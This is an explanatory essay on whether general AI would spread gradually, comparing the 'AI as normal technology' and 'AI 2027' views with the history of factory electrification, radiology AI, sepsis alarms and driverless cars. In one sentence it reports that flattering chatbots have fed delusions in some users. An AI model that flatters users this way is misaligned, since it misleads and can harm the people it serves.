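# Would general AI be deployed gradually, and would people see it coming?

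## What is being claimed when people say general AI would arrive gradually?

General AI, also called artificial general intelligence or AGI, is an AI system that could do virtually all the cognitive work people can do, including learning new jobs. Several companies, including OpenAI, are openly trying to build one. Researchers disagree about what would happen if they succeeded. Some expect decades of gradual change, because people would still have to build products around the system, test them and reorganise work to suit them. Some of these researchers also conclude that society would see the change coming. Others think a general AI could do much of that work itself, or that AI research could speed up inside the laboratories before most of the economy had changed. The question is difficult partly because "gradual" can mean several things, which the example of an ordinary office helps to distinguish.

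### A hospital billing office

Suppose a hospital has clerks who ask insurers for approval before a treatment (prior authorisation), check what each patient's plan covers, and appeal when an insurer refuses to pay. A laboratory then trains a model that, in tests, reads a patient's record and writes an appeal as good as an experienced clerk's. Nothing in the hospital has changed yet, but the model already has a capability, which is something a system can do when tested, whether or not anyone uses it for that.

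Someone then has to turn the model into a tool that a clerk can open. In *Damn it, they're good*, the physician Robert Wachter describes AI companies, start-ups and Epic, the dominant American supplier of electronic patient records, competing to sell such tools to hospitals. Release means making a system available to users. Adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use it, and it can come long after release. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) give the example of ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer. Almost a year after OpenAI released them, fewer than 1% of users were using them on any given day.

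Organisations can also adopt AI without changing their work much. Narayanan and Kapoor mention an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors reported using AI, but that count includes using it to transcribe dictated notes. In the opinion piece *Beyond Generative AI*, Benjamin Easton writes that health organisations widely use AI to draft appeals and patient summaries, but approvals and refusals remain a bottleneck because a shortage of text never caused the delay. He proposes AI agents that carry out the whole procedure. For that to become routine, the insurer has to accept submissions from software, the hospital has to decide who answers for a false statement, and the clerks' jobs have to change. Diffusion is the spread of a technology through a society, including changes of this kind in work, organisations and law.

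Deployment here means the whole course from a working system to routine use. Narayanan and Kapoor use the word only for release, which is why they insist that "deployment is not diffusion". Deployment can take years even at one institution. Summa Health, an American community health system, spent four years testing an algorithm that warns of sepsis, with hundreds of thousands of dollars in federal grants and a critical care nurse hired for the purpose, according to a STAT report relayed by Naked Capitalism's *Coffee Break* (2025). The billing tool would presumably take less time, because a clumsy appeal mostly costs money while a missed sepsis case can kill, but we can't tell how much less from one hospital system.

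### Four stages

Narayanan and Kapoor divide this course into stages, borrowing from the older theory of how innovations spread. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the essay of April 2025 that gave their position its name, they call the development of new AI methods "invention" and the development of products that use those methods "innovation". Diffusion comes after both. Slides for a talk of the same title by Narayanan split diffusion in two, early adoption and adaptation, and give each stage an example and a measure. Applied to the billing office, the scheme looks like this:

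| Stage | Narayanan's example | How to measure it | In the billing office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks (standard tests) | A model writes a sound appeal from a patient's record |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Studies of how much the tool helps its users | A supplier builds the model into its billing software |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Some clerks try it and learn where it fails |
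| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Hospital and insurers rebuild the approval process around it |

Benchmark scores measure progress only at the first stage. The stages also affect one another. Narayanan thinks AI systems have mostly exhausted what they can learn from the internet and must now learn by doing, so slow adoption also holds back the products. He gives the example of self-driving cars, which took decades. Each stage has its own engineering and institutional obstacles, from unreliable output to liability law, and a delay at any stage delays the last one.

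### What would count as general AI

Unlike the appeal-writing model, a general AI would join the billing office much like a new employee. It would learn the hospital's procedures, notice that one insurer had changed its forms, and take on a different job when the appeals ran out.

Whether general AI would arrive gradually can depend on how it is defined. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI as Normal Technology, sorts existing definitions by whether they refer to a system's impact on the world, its inner workings, or its behaviour in controlled tests. OpenAI's 2018 definition, systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", is about impact. It nearly guarantees a gradual arrival, because nobody could confirm that a system qualified until people had put it to work nearly everywhere. Under a definition based on tests, a system could qualify years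 before workplaces changed, and some well-known commentators were already calling OpenAI's o3 model a kind of AGI in 2025.

Defining general AI by its abilities, including the ability to learn new jobs, doesn't settle how quickly people will use it. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can separate ability from use so cleanly. They point out that whether an AI can do a medical researcher's job depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people. This is a fair point about doing the job, but it is less convincing about ability, because a newly hired researcher also needs permission for her experiments and can be competent before she gets it.

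### Three claims in one word

People who say that general AI would arrive gradually may mean any of the following:

1. Capabilities grow slowly.
2. People put capabilities to use slowly, even once the capabilities exist.
3. People foresee the change.

None of these claims implies another, but arguments often switch between them. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks blames many bad predictions on people switching between the time scales of research and deployment. He estimates that new ideas take ten to twenty years to reach solid laboratory demonstrations, which is a version of slow capability.

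Narayanan and Kapoor expect the effects of AI to be slow "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly". When disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 model brought them new sympathisers in 2025, they replied that neither a weak release nor a breakthrough the next day would be a reason to change one's mind about their view. Even a steep rise in test scores therefore does not refute their prediction that AI will be put to use slowly. Only figures on use can refute it, and these become available later than test scores.

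The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, held nearly the opposite view. He argued that every job involves a hundred small judgements a day that depend on context picked up at work, and that no laboratory can train all of them into a model in advance. For example, a clerk remembers why an insurer refused one claim and writes the next one differently. In his view, firms have good reason to hold back until models can learn like that, and he dismissed talk of slow diffusion as "cope for missing capabilities". He put "actual AGI" a decade or two away, and expected it to bring billions of humanlike minds on servers, able to copy themselves and merge what each had learned. On this view, general AI would be widely used soon after it was developed.

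Slow adoption does not guarantee foresight either. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a technology's social effects are harder to predict than its technical progress, so they disagree with anyone who cites them to argue that gradual change will be foreseen. They note that AI companions, and the delusions that flattering chatbots have fed in some users, took most observers by surprise, while the widely predicted manipulation of elections had not materialised when they wrote in September 2025. The billing tool could spread over fifteen years and still have effects that few people predicted. Insurers might answer automated appeals with automated refusals, leaving both sides with more paperwork and patients waiting just as long. Narayanan and Kapoor already see similar contests absorbing the gains from AI in legal services.

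A smooth rise in capability can also surprise people if it is fast. Capability is often measured by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. Suppose a model's horizon is one hour today and doubles every four months. It will be 8 hours after one year, 64 after two, and 512 after three, or about three months of full-time work. This growth has no discontinuity, meaning no jump worth many years of progress at the earlier rate. But the horizon is only 20 hours a year before it reaches 160, a full working month, so a manager who plans around what the tool can do today will underestimate what it can do a year later.

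Forecasting the date is no easier. If the doubling takes six months instead of four, the same working month arrives after about 44 months instead of 29. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that small differences in how fast an exponential accelerates become large differences in when things happen.

People can also foresee very fast change. Somebody might correctly forecast a sudden transformation, but that would be little help to a hospital that had not read the forecast, or had read it alongside five others and believed a different one. Any claim that "people" will see general AI coming has to specify which people, and whether they would know early enough to act.

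### Where the camps stand

The fastest forecasts depend on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research faster. This loop might drive a rapid, accelerating rise in capability, called an intelligence explosion. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who proposed it in 1965. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would design better machines than people could.

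People now use the term "recursive self-improvement" more loosely. According to Ramez Naam in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, they apply it even to AI that merely makes human researchers more productive. Narayanan warned in autumn 2026 that a laboratory can delegate tasks to AI without automating its research process, and can automate that process without making faster progress.

The best-known fast forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, published two weeks before Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. They expect AI to transform the world radically within a decade. Still, in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement with Narayanan and Kapoor published in Asterisk in November 2025, they describe progress as continuous, with a sharp acceleration around the time AI systems automate AI research. When the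 statement was published, the median date for "strong AGI" was 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland, all somewhat later than their estimates when the scenario came out.

Those dates are a year old. Mowshowitz reports that the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, and Patel had both moved towards shorter timelines by November 2026, after the evaluation group METR reported on the pace of research at Anthropic. Narayanan had held to his position that summer, telling Yascha Mounk in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* that the large effects would take decades, "not months or years". The same month, in a keynote titled *What will be left for us to work on?*, he said the framework holds unless some discontinuity, such as one from recursive self-improvement, makes future impacts unlike past ones.

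### The agreement of November 2025

The two camps agreed on a surprising amount given how far apart they are, including several forecasts about benchmarks. They mainly agreed about the years before and after strong AGI. By strong AGI they mean systems that learn, adapt, generalise, act autonomously and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and that do virtually everything people do "just as well but faster and cheaper". This is a higher bar than general AI as defined above, which need not match the best people or cost less than anyone.

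Both camps hold that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI arrives. "Normal" here means comparable to electricity or the internet, so its effects could still be very large. When a system automates one task, the people who did it can usually move to another. Similarly, automating one part of AI research leaves another part as the bottleneck (the slowest necessary step), so research as a whole speeds up only moderately. Industries hand over work bit by bit as they come to trust the systems and build workflows around them. The *AI 2027* camp added in a footnote that AI might stop being normal somewhat before the first strong AGI, especially if the last stretch is long.

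The camps also agree that strong AGI built and deployed within the next decade would not be normal at all, because displaced workers could no longer move to tasks that the machine couldn't learn. If one of today's tools takes over a clerk's appeal letters, she can move to the disputes that it handles badly. A strong AGI would by definition learn to handle those disputes at least as well as she could, and then do the same with her next job.

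This concession weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's position less than it might seem to. They regard strong AGI as a joint property of a system and its environment, and doubt that anyone could produce it in a laboratory by scaling up language models. In their view, building it would require a long period of interaction with the real world, which would determine how fast it could be developed. They accept that their view will have failed if strong AGI is in use within a decade. If development is slower, they think the framework could stay useful, though they decline to predict the eventual outcome.

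In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the critic who writes as oliviahelens accepts that impacts may well be gradual "at first", but argues that this does not show the technology is continuous with earlier ones. The joint statement partly supports her, because both camps accept that AI could begin gradually and still reach a later stage that the history of electricity would not help anyone predict.

The agreement also doesn't cover a strong AGI that has been developed but not deployed, because its wording ties the two together. For example, a laboratory might have a working strong AGI in 2032 while the hospital still relies on clerks. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this could happen, because they think the system would have needed years of use in places like the hospital to become that capable. *AI 2027* treats it as possible and expects transformation to follow quickly. The dispute is therefore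 about whether a system can acquire general ability before the world has adopted it, and how much work people would still have to do to put it to use.

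## How long did earlier technologies take to spread, and why?

People who expect general AI to arrive gradually often argue from the history of the electric motor. The economic historian Paul David made the comparison between electricity and computers famous in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), a reply to the economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David argued that electricity had once looked just as disappointing. In 1899, nearly two decades after Edison's first generating stations, about 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors made up less than 5% of the capacity for driving factory machinery. The factory share took roughly another two decades to reach half.

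### From one engine to many motors

Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, used what engineers and factory owners wrote at the time to reconstruct the change. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine usually turned steel "line shafts" that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop a whole room or the whole factory.

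Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electric motors in 1883. For about a decade, most of them put a motor where the engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms. The motor let the mill draw power from a dam upriver, but the work inside the building didn't change. For a large plant without cheap water power nearby, steam was usually still cheaper.

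In the 1890s some new factories adopted "group drive", in which each cluster of machines had its own electric motor and short shaft. General Electric's works at Schenectady had 43 such motors. A department could switch off its shaft when it had no work, and owners could put related machines in one shop. Coal use typically fell by 20 to 25%. But fuel for power was only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of making a product, so even a 25% saving cut total costs by less than 1%.

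The large gains came with "unit drive", in which every machine had its own motor. Without shafting, owners could arrange machines in the order the work passed between them, and overhead cranes could reach any part of the floor. The US Government Printing Office fitted forty more presses into the same floor area. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised reports from manufacturers whose output had often risen by 20 or 30% with the same space, machinery and number of workers. Satisfied owners were presumably more likely to report, so the typical gain may have been smaller, but even a tenth of the reported gain would have been worth more than the coal.

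The new layout also changed people's jobs. According to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*, workers could set the pace in the new factories, whereas the steam engine had set it in the old ones.

### Why the factories waited

Rebuilding paid well, but owners were slow to do it. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the slow pace before the 1920s largely to old factories that still worked. An owner with a sound building and a paid-for engine had to compare the full price of a new plant with only the running costs of the old one. Unit drive also needed motors with five to seven times the total capacity of group drive, because each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load. Many owners therefore added motors to their existing plants and got only part of the benefit.

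Electricity was also expensive or unavailable in many places. Its real price fell substantially only after 1914–1917, as large central stations overtook the generators inside factories. Politics also mattered, because utilities largely escaped regulation by town governments, came under state regulators, and raised the money for regional networks. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025), a study of North Carolina manufacturers between 1905 and 1926, likewise traces delays to transmission and finance. It also compares individual firms, which national totals cannot do, and finds that manufacturers who electrified increased their output and productivity relative to those who did not. Average wages rose too, but the premium for skill increased and labour's share of income fell.

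Electric motors provided 25% of the capacity for driving machinery in 1909, just over half in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. Productivity rose much less smoothly. David and Wright calculate that manufacturing output grew by less than 1% a year relative to labour and capital for some three decades, and then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups. Electricity was not the only reason. Employers also had to get more from each worker, because war and then legislation had ended mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade before. Still, electricity had been spreading for forty years when it contributed to this acceleration, which nobody could have predicted from the productivity figures for 1915.

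Engineers foresaw the technical outcome. By 1904 most observers expected unit drive to take over for nearly all large tools, and one engineer, G. S. Dunn, was confident that even very small machines would soon have their own motors. He was right about the change, but it took longer than he expected. Group drive stayed common through the First World War and still had vigorous defenders in 1926.

### The S-curve

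Economists often describe the spread of a technology with a logistic curve:

s(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−k(t−t0)))

Here s(t) is the share of eventual users who have adopted by year t, t0 is the year in which that share reaches one half, and k sets the speed. Adoption is slow at first, when there are few users to copy, and slow again at the end, when few people are left to persuade. When s is 10%, e^(−k(t−t0)) equals 9, which happens (ln 9)/k years before t0. By symmetry, the share reaches 90% the same number of years after t0. Adoption therefore takes (2 ln 9)/k years, or about 4.4/k, to go from 10% to 90%.

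With t0 at 1919 and k at 0.12, the curve gives 23% for 1909 and 77% for 1929, close to the actual shares of factory power. Going from 10% to 90% takes about 37 years at that speed. The fit is worse at the start, where the curve gives 8% for 1899 and the true figure was under 5%. Someone who fitted the curve in 1909 using only the 1899 and 1909 figures would have expected motors to reach 78% by about 1922, seven years too early.

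The formula also works better for counting users than for measuring use. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that technologies do not spread logistically when measured by how intensively people use them. *The Intensive Margin of Technology Adoption* illustrates this with a graph of landline calls relative to national output in countries from the United States to Malawi. The lines look roughly like a single curve shifted sideways and up or down. A sideways shift means a country started later, and a downward shift means it uses the technology less. A survey that asks people only whether they have used AI can pick up the delay but not how much countries differ in their use of it.

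### Lags across countries

Electrification in America is only one case. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies, including steamships, telegraphs, cars, MRI scanners and personal computers, in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention.

Good records of first use are scarce, so Comin and Hobijn inferred when each country adopted a technology from how its use grew afterwards. In their model, use grows quickly just after adoption and then slows, so a country where use is still growing quickly, after allowing for the growth of its economy, must have adopted the technology recently. They estimated the shape of this growth curve from American data, then found the adoption date that best fitted the data for each other country. For steam and motor merchant ships, they measured the delay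 from an American steamboat patent of 1788 and estimated adoption dates of 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria.

The working version, Comin and Hobijn (2008), put the average at 47 years and the median at 35, so some very late adopters pull the average up. The method is also fairly rough. Nearly a third of the estimates implied that a country had adopted a technology more than ten years before it was invented, and Comin and Hobijn excluded these estimates.

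Their more important finding for AI is that the lags have shortened. If one technology appeared ten years after another, its adoption lag was 4.3 years shorter on average. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half the countries in the sample, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. Some of this could be an artefact, because the data stop in 2003 and so can't show a fifty-year lag for a technology from the 1970s. But the trend is almost as steep before 1950, where that problem is smaller. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, extended the method to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years, which also declined over time. The decline can't continue indefinitely, because at 4.3 years per decade a 15-year lag would reach zero in about 35 years.

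The 45-year figure is a poor forecast for AI in an American hospital. It is too long because it averages in countries that got each technology very late, but too short as a measure of deployment because it runs only to the start of use. Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*, found that rich and poor countries have converged in how soon they adopt technologies but diverged in how widely they use them afterwards. The historical evidence for faster early adoption is therefore much stronger than the evidence for faster diffusion afterwards.

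### Why the gains can be hard to see

Firms that do reorganise may look less productive for a while. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explained why in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Statisticians count a machine as an investment, but when a firm spends the same money on redesigning procedures and retraining staff, they mostly record the cost and not the asset it creates.

Suppose ten clerks in the hospital billing office handle 1,000 appeals a week, or 100 each. For a year, two of them redesign the process while the other eight handle 800 appeals a week. Measured productivity drops to 80 appeals per clerk, although the redesign is also valuable work. When the new process is running, the ten clerks handle 1,500 appeals a week, or 150 each. Measured productivity has risen almost 90% from its low point, which overstates the improvement because part of the rise is the return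 on a year of unrecorded investment. On a graph, the dip followed by the climb looks like a J.

This explanation differs from David's, but is compatible with it. In David's account, most of the gains from electricity had not yet happened in 1900, whereas in the J-curve firms are already creating something of value that does not appear in the statistics. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official level once they counted the hidden investment that accompanied computer hardware and software. They estimated that investment partly from firms' stock-market values, which can also reflect market power or investors' optimism, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

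The J-curve makes disappointing productivity figures hard to interpret, because they may mean either that firms are busy reorganising or that the technology isn't much use. Telling these apart requires evidence of the reorganisation itself, such as staff time spent redesigning work. Without that evidence, one could use the J-curve to explain away disappointing figures for almost any technology, for almost any length of time.

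### Would AI disappear into the growth trend?

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, thinks AI may never produce a visible jump in economic growth. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025, he said he had looked for the effects of computers and mobile phones in the GDP figures and could not find them. In his view, technologies improve and spread so gradually that their effects average out into the same growth of about 2% a year. He noted that even the iPhone first came out without an app store. He regards AI as a continuation of computing and expects its effects to average out in the same way.

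The missing jump is weaker evidence than it looks, because growth might have slowed without computers. In that case, they contributed a lot to the steady 2%. A jump can also be clearer in one sector than in the whole economy. David and Wright cite estimates that productivity rose over the 1920s by about 22% across the American private economy and by 76% in manufacturing, a clear break in the sector that had rebuilt its factories.

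Patel objected that general AI would supply labour itself, whereas earlier inventions gave workers better tools. He also pointed out that growth had accelerated before, in the Industrial Revolution. Karpathy replied that Patel was assuming a sudden jump with no precedent. Karpathy's argument seems reasonable for AI that takes over some tasks and leaves the rest to people. It is much less persuasive for a general AI, because no technology in the historical record he relies on could also learn the next job.

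### How well does the comparison fit AI?

AI reaches its users differently from electricity. A factory owner in 1900 needed a power line or a generator, then motors and wiring, and eventually a new building. A hospital's billing office already has computers and an internet connection, so a supplier can offer a new model to every clerk on the day of its release. Somebody still has to build data centres, and a shortage of them could restrict use, but the hospital doesn't have to buy one. Office work therefore avoids most of the delay in getting access and much of the cost of equipment. A robot for the hospital's laundry would still have to be manufactured, paid for and installed.

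The forty years that electrification took are a weak basis for predicting how fast AI will spread. David and Wright attribute the delay mainly to owners not wanting to abandon usable factories. A hospital can run an AI tool beside its old software and cancel the subscription if the tool disappoints. The hospital's record systems, contracts and staff roles are its equivalent of the old factory, but it can change many of these without demolishing anything.

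Reorganisation is still necessary, and in one respect it may be harder than before. A factory owner could order his machines moved, but the hospital can't redesign the approval process alone, because the insurer runs half of it. If clerks only write their appeals faster, the process itself stays the same, as the mill's layout did when its owner replaced the engine but kept the shafts.

It is less clear how much the need for new skills would slow the spread of general AI. A motor could not learn a trade or explain its own use, but a clerk can ask a language model for help in ordinary English, which should shorten training. However, manufacturers soon learned to run motors. They took longer to work out how to design a factory that no longer needed shafts, and they learned this by building factories and comparing results. Such knowledge can spread quickly once somebody has it. Ford publicised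 the details of his assembly line, and other manufacturers copied it widely in the 1920s. A model might also suggest a better approval process, but whether a general AI could carry out the change is a separate dispute.

Existing networks don't settle the legal questions. Electric utilities could build regional grids more easily once individual towns no longer controlled them, so changing the rules was part of making the technology useful. The billing office likewise still needs rules on liability and on submissions from software. A government could settle both questions quickly if it wanted to, but it would not have to do so just because models improved.

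## What engineering does it take to put a capable system to work?

A hospital billing office that wants to depend on a language model for its appeals needs a service that works with real patients' records, handles unusual cases as well as ordinary ones, and has someone answerable for its mistakes. So far, people have done most of the work of turning models into such services. The case for gradual deployment depends heavily on how much of this work there is and how fast it can be done.

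### From a model to a billing service

Somebody first has to find a use worth building a tool for, and test scores are a poor guide to that. Narayanan remarks in his slides that AI can pass the bar exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions. In the billing office, a tool that catches faulty requests before they go out might be worth more than one that writes letters. Models write well, but slow writing is not what holds up approvals. The clerks probably know this already, and a good product designer will spend enough time with them to learn it.

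Engineers then have to connect the model to the hospital's data and software. The patient's history is in one system, the insurer's rules are in a PDF, and the appeal goes through a website with a separate login for each clerk. Most of this work is routine programming. The harder part is deciding what the model may read and change, and learning local habits that hospitals rarely write down, such as that doctors at this one tend to copy old diagnoses into new notes.

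The connected tool will handle typical appeals, but it will also get unusual ones, such as an appeal for a patient with two insurers or for a newborn whose record is still under her mother's name. Experienced clerks can recall many such cases, and engineers can write instructions for each or have the tool pass them to a person. Nobody can list them all, so the tool also needs a way to detect that a case is unusual.

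The office could test the tool on last year's appeals, then let it draft letters alongside the clerks without sending them. Someone has to choose what to measure. A fluent appeal that the insurer rejects is a failure, but the insurer's answer may take weeks, and last year's records show only how insurers responded to the letters clerks sent.

Lawyers have to settle who pays if a letter misstates a patient's condition, since the hospital, the supplier and the clerk who sent it might all be liable. An easy compromise is to have a clerk approve every letter, but the checking uses up much of the time the tool saves. If a clerk needs 20 minutes to write a letter and 12 to check one properly against the record, the tool saves at most 8 minutes a letter.

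Managers can save more by redesigning the work, for example by having clerks check only letters that involve large sums or that the tool marks as doubtful. The clerks then have to learn where the tool fails, and learn it again when the supplier changes the model. Narayanan considers new workflows and new skills the real bottleneck, according to the technology publisher O'Reilly. He called model changes "a whole new switching cost" when users protested at losing the "personality" of GPT-4.

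Few hospitals employ people who can do all of this. AI laboratories, including OpenAI, now send some of their own engineers to work inside client firms, often under the title "forward-deployed engineer", which suggests that their models need adapting to each client. The practice may also speed up deployment, because an engineer who has connected one hospital's billing system should need less time to connect the next.

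### Why 99% may not be enough

The capability–reliability gap is the difference between a system sometimes doing a task and doing it dependably enough for people to trust it with the task. The gap is wide for long tasks even when errors are rare. If a system gets each step right with probability p, and errors at different steps are independent, it completes n steps without an error with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, it completes a 50-step task about 61% of the time, and at 99.9%, about 95% of the time. To complete 99% of such tasks, it could make only about one error in 5,000 steps. Someone watching a short demonstration could not tell these systems apart.

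Checking each step raises the success rate considerably. Suppose a checker (a person, an ordinary program or another copy of the model) reviews every step, and the system retries once whenever the checker finds an error. If the model makes an error in 1% of steps and the checker catches 90% of errors, the checker misses an error in 0.1% of steps. In about another 0.01%, it catches the error but the retry also fails. The combined error rate is about 0.11%, so 50 steps now succeed about 95% of the time, which is about the same as if the model's own error rate had fallen tenfold.

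| Success per step | 50 steps, no checker | Checker catches half the errors | Checker catches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8% | 26% | 70% |
| 99% | 61% | 78% | 95% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 98% | 99.5% |

These figures assume that a retry is as likely to succeed as a first attempt. That is optimistic when the mistake comes from missing information, because the system will probably repeat it. A second copy of the same model may also be a weak checker, since it can misread an insurer's form the same way the first did.

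If nobody can check the individual steps, the system can repeat the whole task. With a dependable test at the end, two attempts raise the 61% success rate to about 84%, and three raise it to 94%. Retrying works for a computer program, which an engineer can run and throw away, but not for an appeal the office has already sent or a car that has already entered a junction.

The same error rate can therefore be acceptable in one job and too high in another. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, Narayanan said that AI tools that write research reports were more useful than agents that shop on the web because their errors had less serious consequences. He also wanted researchers to measure reliability separately from capability. In February 2026, he and Kapoor published *Towards a science of AI agent reliability*, a paper on how to do this.

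### Epic's sepsis alarm

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can kill quickly, so hospitals want to detect it early. Epic, which supplies patient record systems, offered them a tool that estimates from a patient's record whether they are developing sepsis. The tool looked accurate in internal tests. Researchers at the University of Michigan then compared its warnings with their own patients' outcomes and published the results in 2021. In hospitals, the tool missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. Narayanan and Kapoor cite it as a warning, in a passage that the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* quotes at length.

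Suppose that 70 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis and the tool catches a third of them, or about 23. If it also raises an alarm for 15% of the other 930 patients, the staff receive about 140 false alarms, or six for every real one. After a week of this, a busy nurse may reasonably start to ignore the alarms, and the tool then helps fewer than the 23 patients it catches.

The case is good evidence that a hospital has to test such a tool on its own patients, whatever results the supplier reports. It is weaker evidence that safety concerns slow adoption, because hospitals were already using the tool when the Michigan researchers examined it.

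The AI Futures Project objects that sepsis predictors are an outdated example from the 2010s, when each tool did one thing and a hospital had to buy and install it. Doctors can now consult a chatbot without asking anyone, and many do. The group expects the boldest users to determine how quickly AI is adopted, and says Narayanan and Kapoor have looked only at the most cautious. This is a fair objection to treating the sepsis tool as typical. But a doctor who asks a chatbot for a second opinion can judge the answer herself, while an alarm that monitors every patient overnight has to be right when nobody is checking. A much more capable model would still need testing before a hospital relied on it for that.

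### Radiology after 2016

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He expected AI to do the job better within five to ten years. Ten years later, radiologists are in greater demand than ever. Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*.

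In *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (Works in Progress, 2025), Deena Mousa, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reports that American training programmes in diagnostic radiology offered a record 1,208 places in 2025. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, over 48% more than in 2015. Pay is probably the better indicator of demand, because the number of training places limits the number of radiologists, so weaker demand might lower their pay well before it lowered their number.

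Hinton was closer to the truth about test scores. In 2017 a model called CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. By the time Mousa wrote, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared more than 700 radiology models. But most of them detect one condition in one type of image, and about 60% are for stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer. Accuracy can fall by up to 20 percentage points on images from another hospital, where the scanners and patients differ. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding.

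Pairing a doctor with a machine can also disappoint. The FDA approved software for reading mammograms in 1998, Medicare began paying extra for its use in 2001, and by 2010 it was assisting with about 74% of American mammograms. Yet researchers who studied 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics found that the seven clinics with the software did 20% more biopsies without finding more cancer. A 2004 experiment suggests a reason. Specialists who saw the software's prompts found barely half of the cancers, while those who read the same films without it found 68%. Many seemed to treat a missing prompt as a sign that the film was clean. In terms of the earlier arithmetic, the doctors were no longer checking independently. Medicare ended the extra payment in 2018.

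US law makes it hard to remove the doctor from reading scans. The FDA has one route for tools that assist a physician, who still reads the scan and signs the report, and a much stricter one for tools that work alone. The maker of an autonomous tool has to show that the tool will reject any image it can't read reliably, such as a blurred one. A maker who retrains a model needs new approval, so the products on sale tend to lag behind the best models.

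Malpractice insurers are another obstacle. Because one faulty program can harm many patients before anyone notices, many of their contracts now cover only readings that a licensed physician has reviewed. The maker of IDx-DR, an autonomous test for diabetic eye disease, got around this by accepting liability itself, as long as the clinic follows the approved instructions. Other suppliers can do the same if they are confident enough in a narrow product.

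Radiologists also do more than read scans. A 2012 study at three hospitals, which Mousa cites, found that reading took 36% of their time, and much of the rest went to supervising scans, talking to other doctors and teaching. Reading would take a larger share for a radiologist who doesn't teach. Faster reading can create more work. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists read scans faster, and doctors ordered more of them. Imaging per insured patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008.

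People inside medicine disagree about which obstacle now matters most. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, has said AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists". AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*, an article by a supplier of radiology software, disagrees, arguing that AI cannot yet replace them on any meaningful scale. A radiologist interviewed by Issue Number One (2026), a publication of the City University of New York's journalism school, thought AI in healthcare was closer to where driverless cars had been in 2010 than to where they are now. Both Katz and the supplier have money at stake. As long as the law requires a physician's signature, few hospitals can find out who is right.

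The first decade of radiology AI is strong evidence that good test scores do not predict job losses. It is weaker evidence about general AI, which by definition could read any type of scan, discuss it with the surgeon and teach students. The need for a doctor's signature and for insurance would still be an obstacle to deploying it.

### Driverless cars

Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009. Waymo opened its driverless service in San Francisco in 2022 and in Los Angeles two years later, and it now operates in 15 American cities (*Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). Growth has been much faster than the preparation. Paid rides rose from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026 (*Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, UA.News, relaying TechCrunch). By November 2026 the company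 had 4,488 driverless vehicles and was recalling all of them (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

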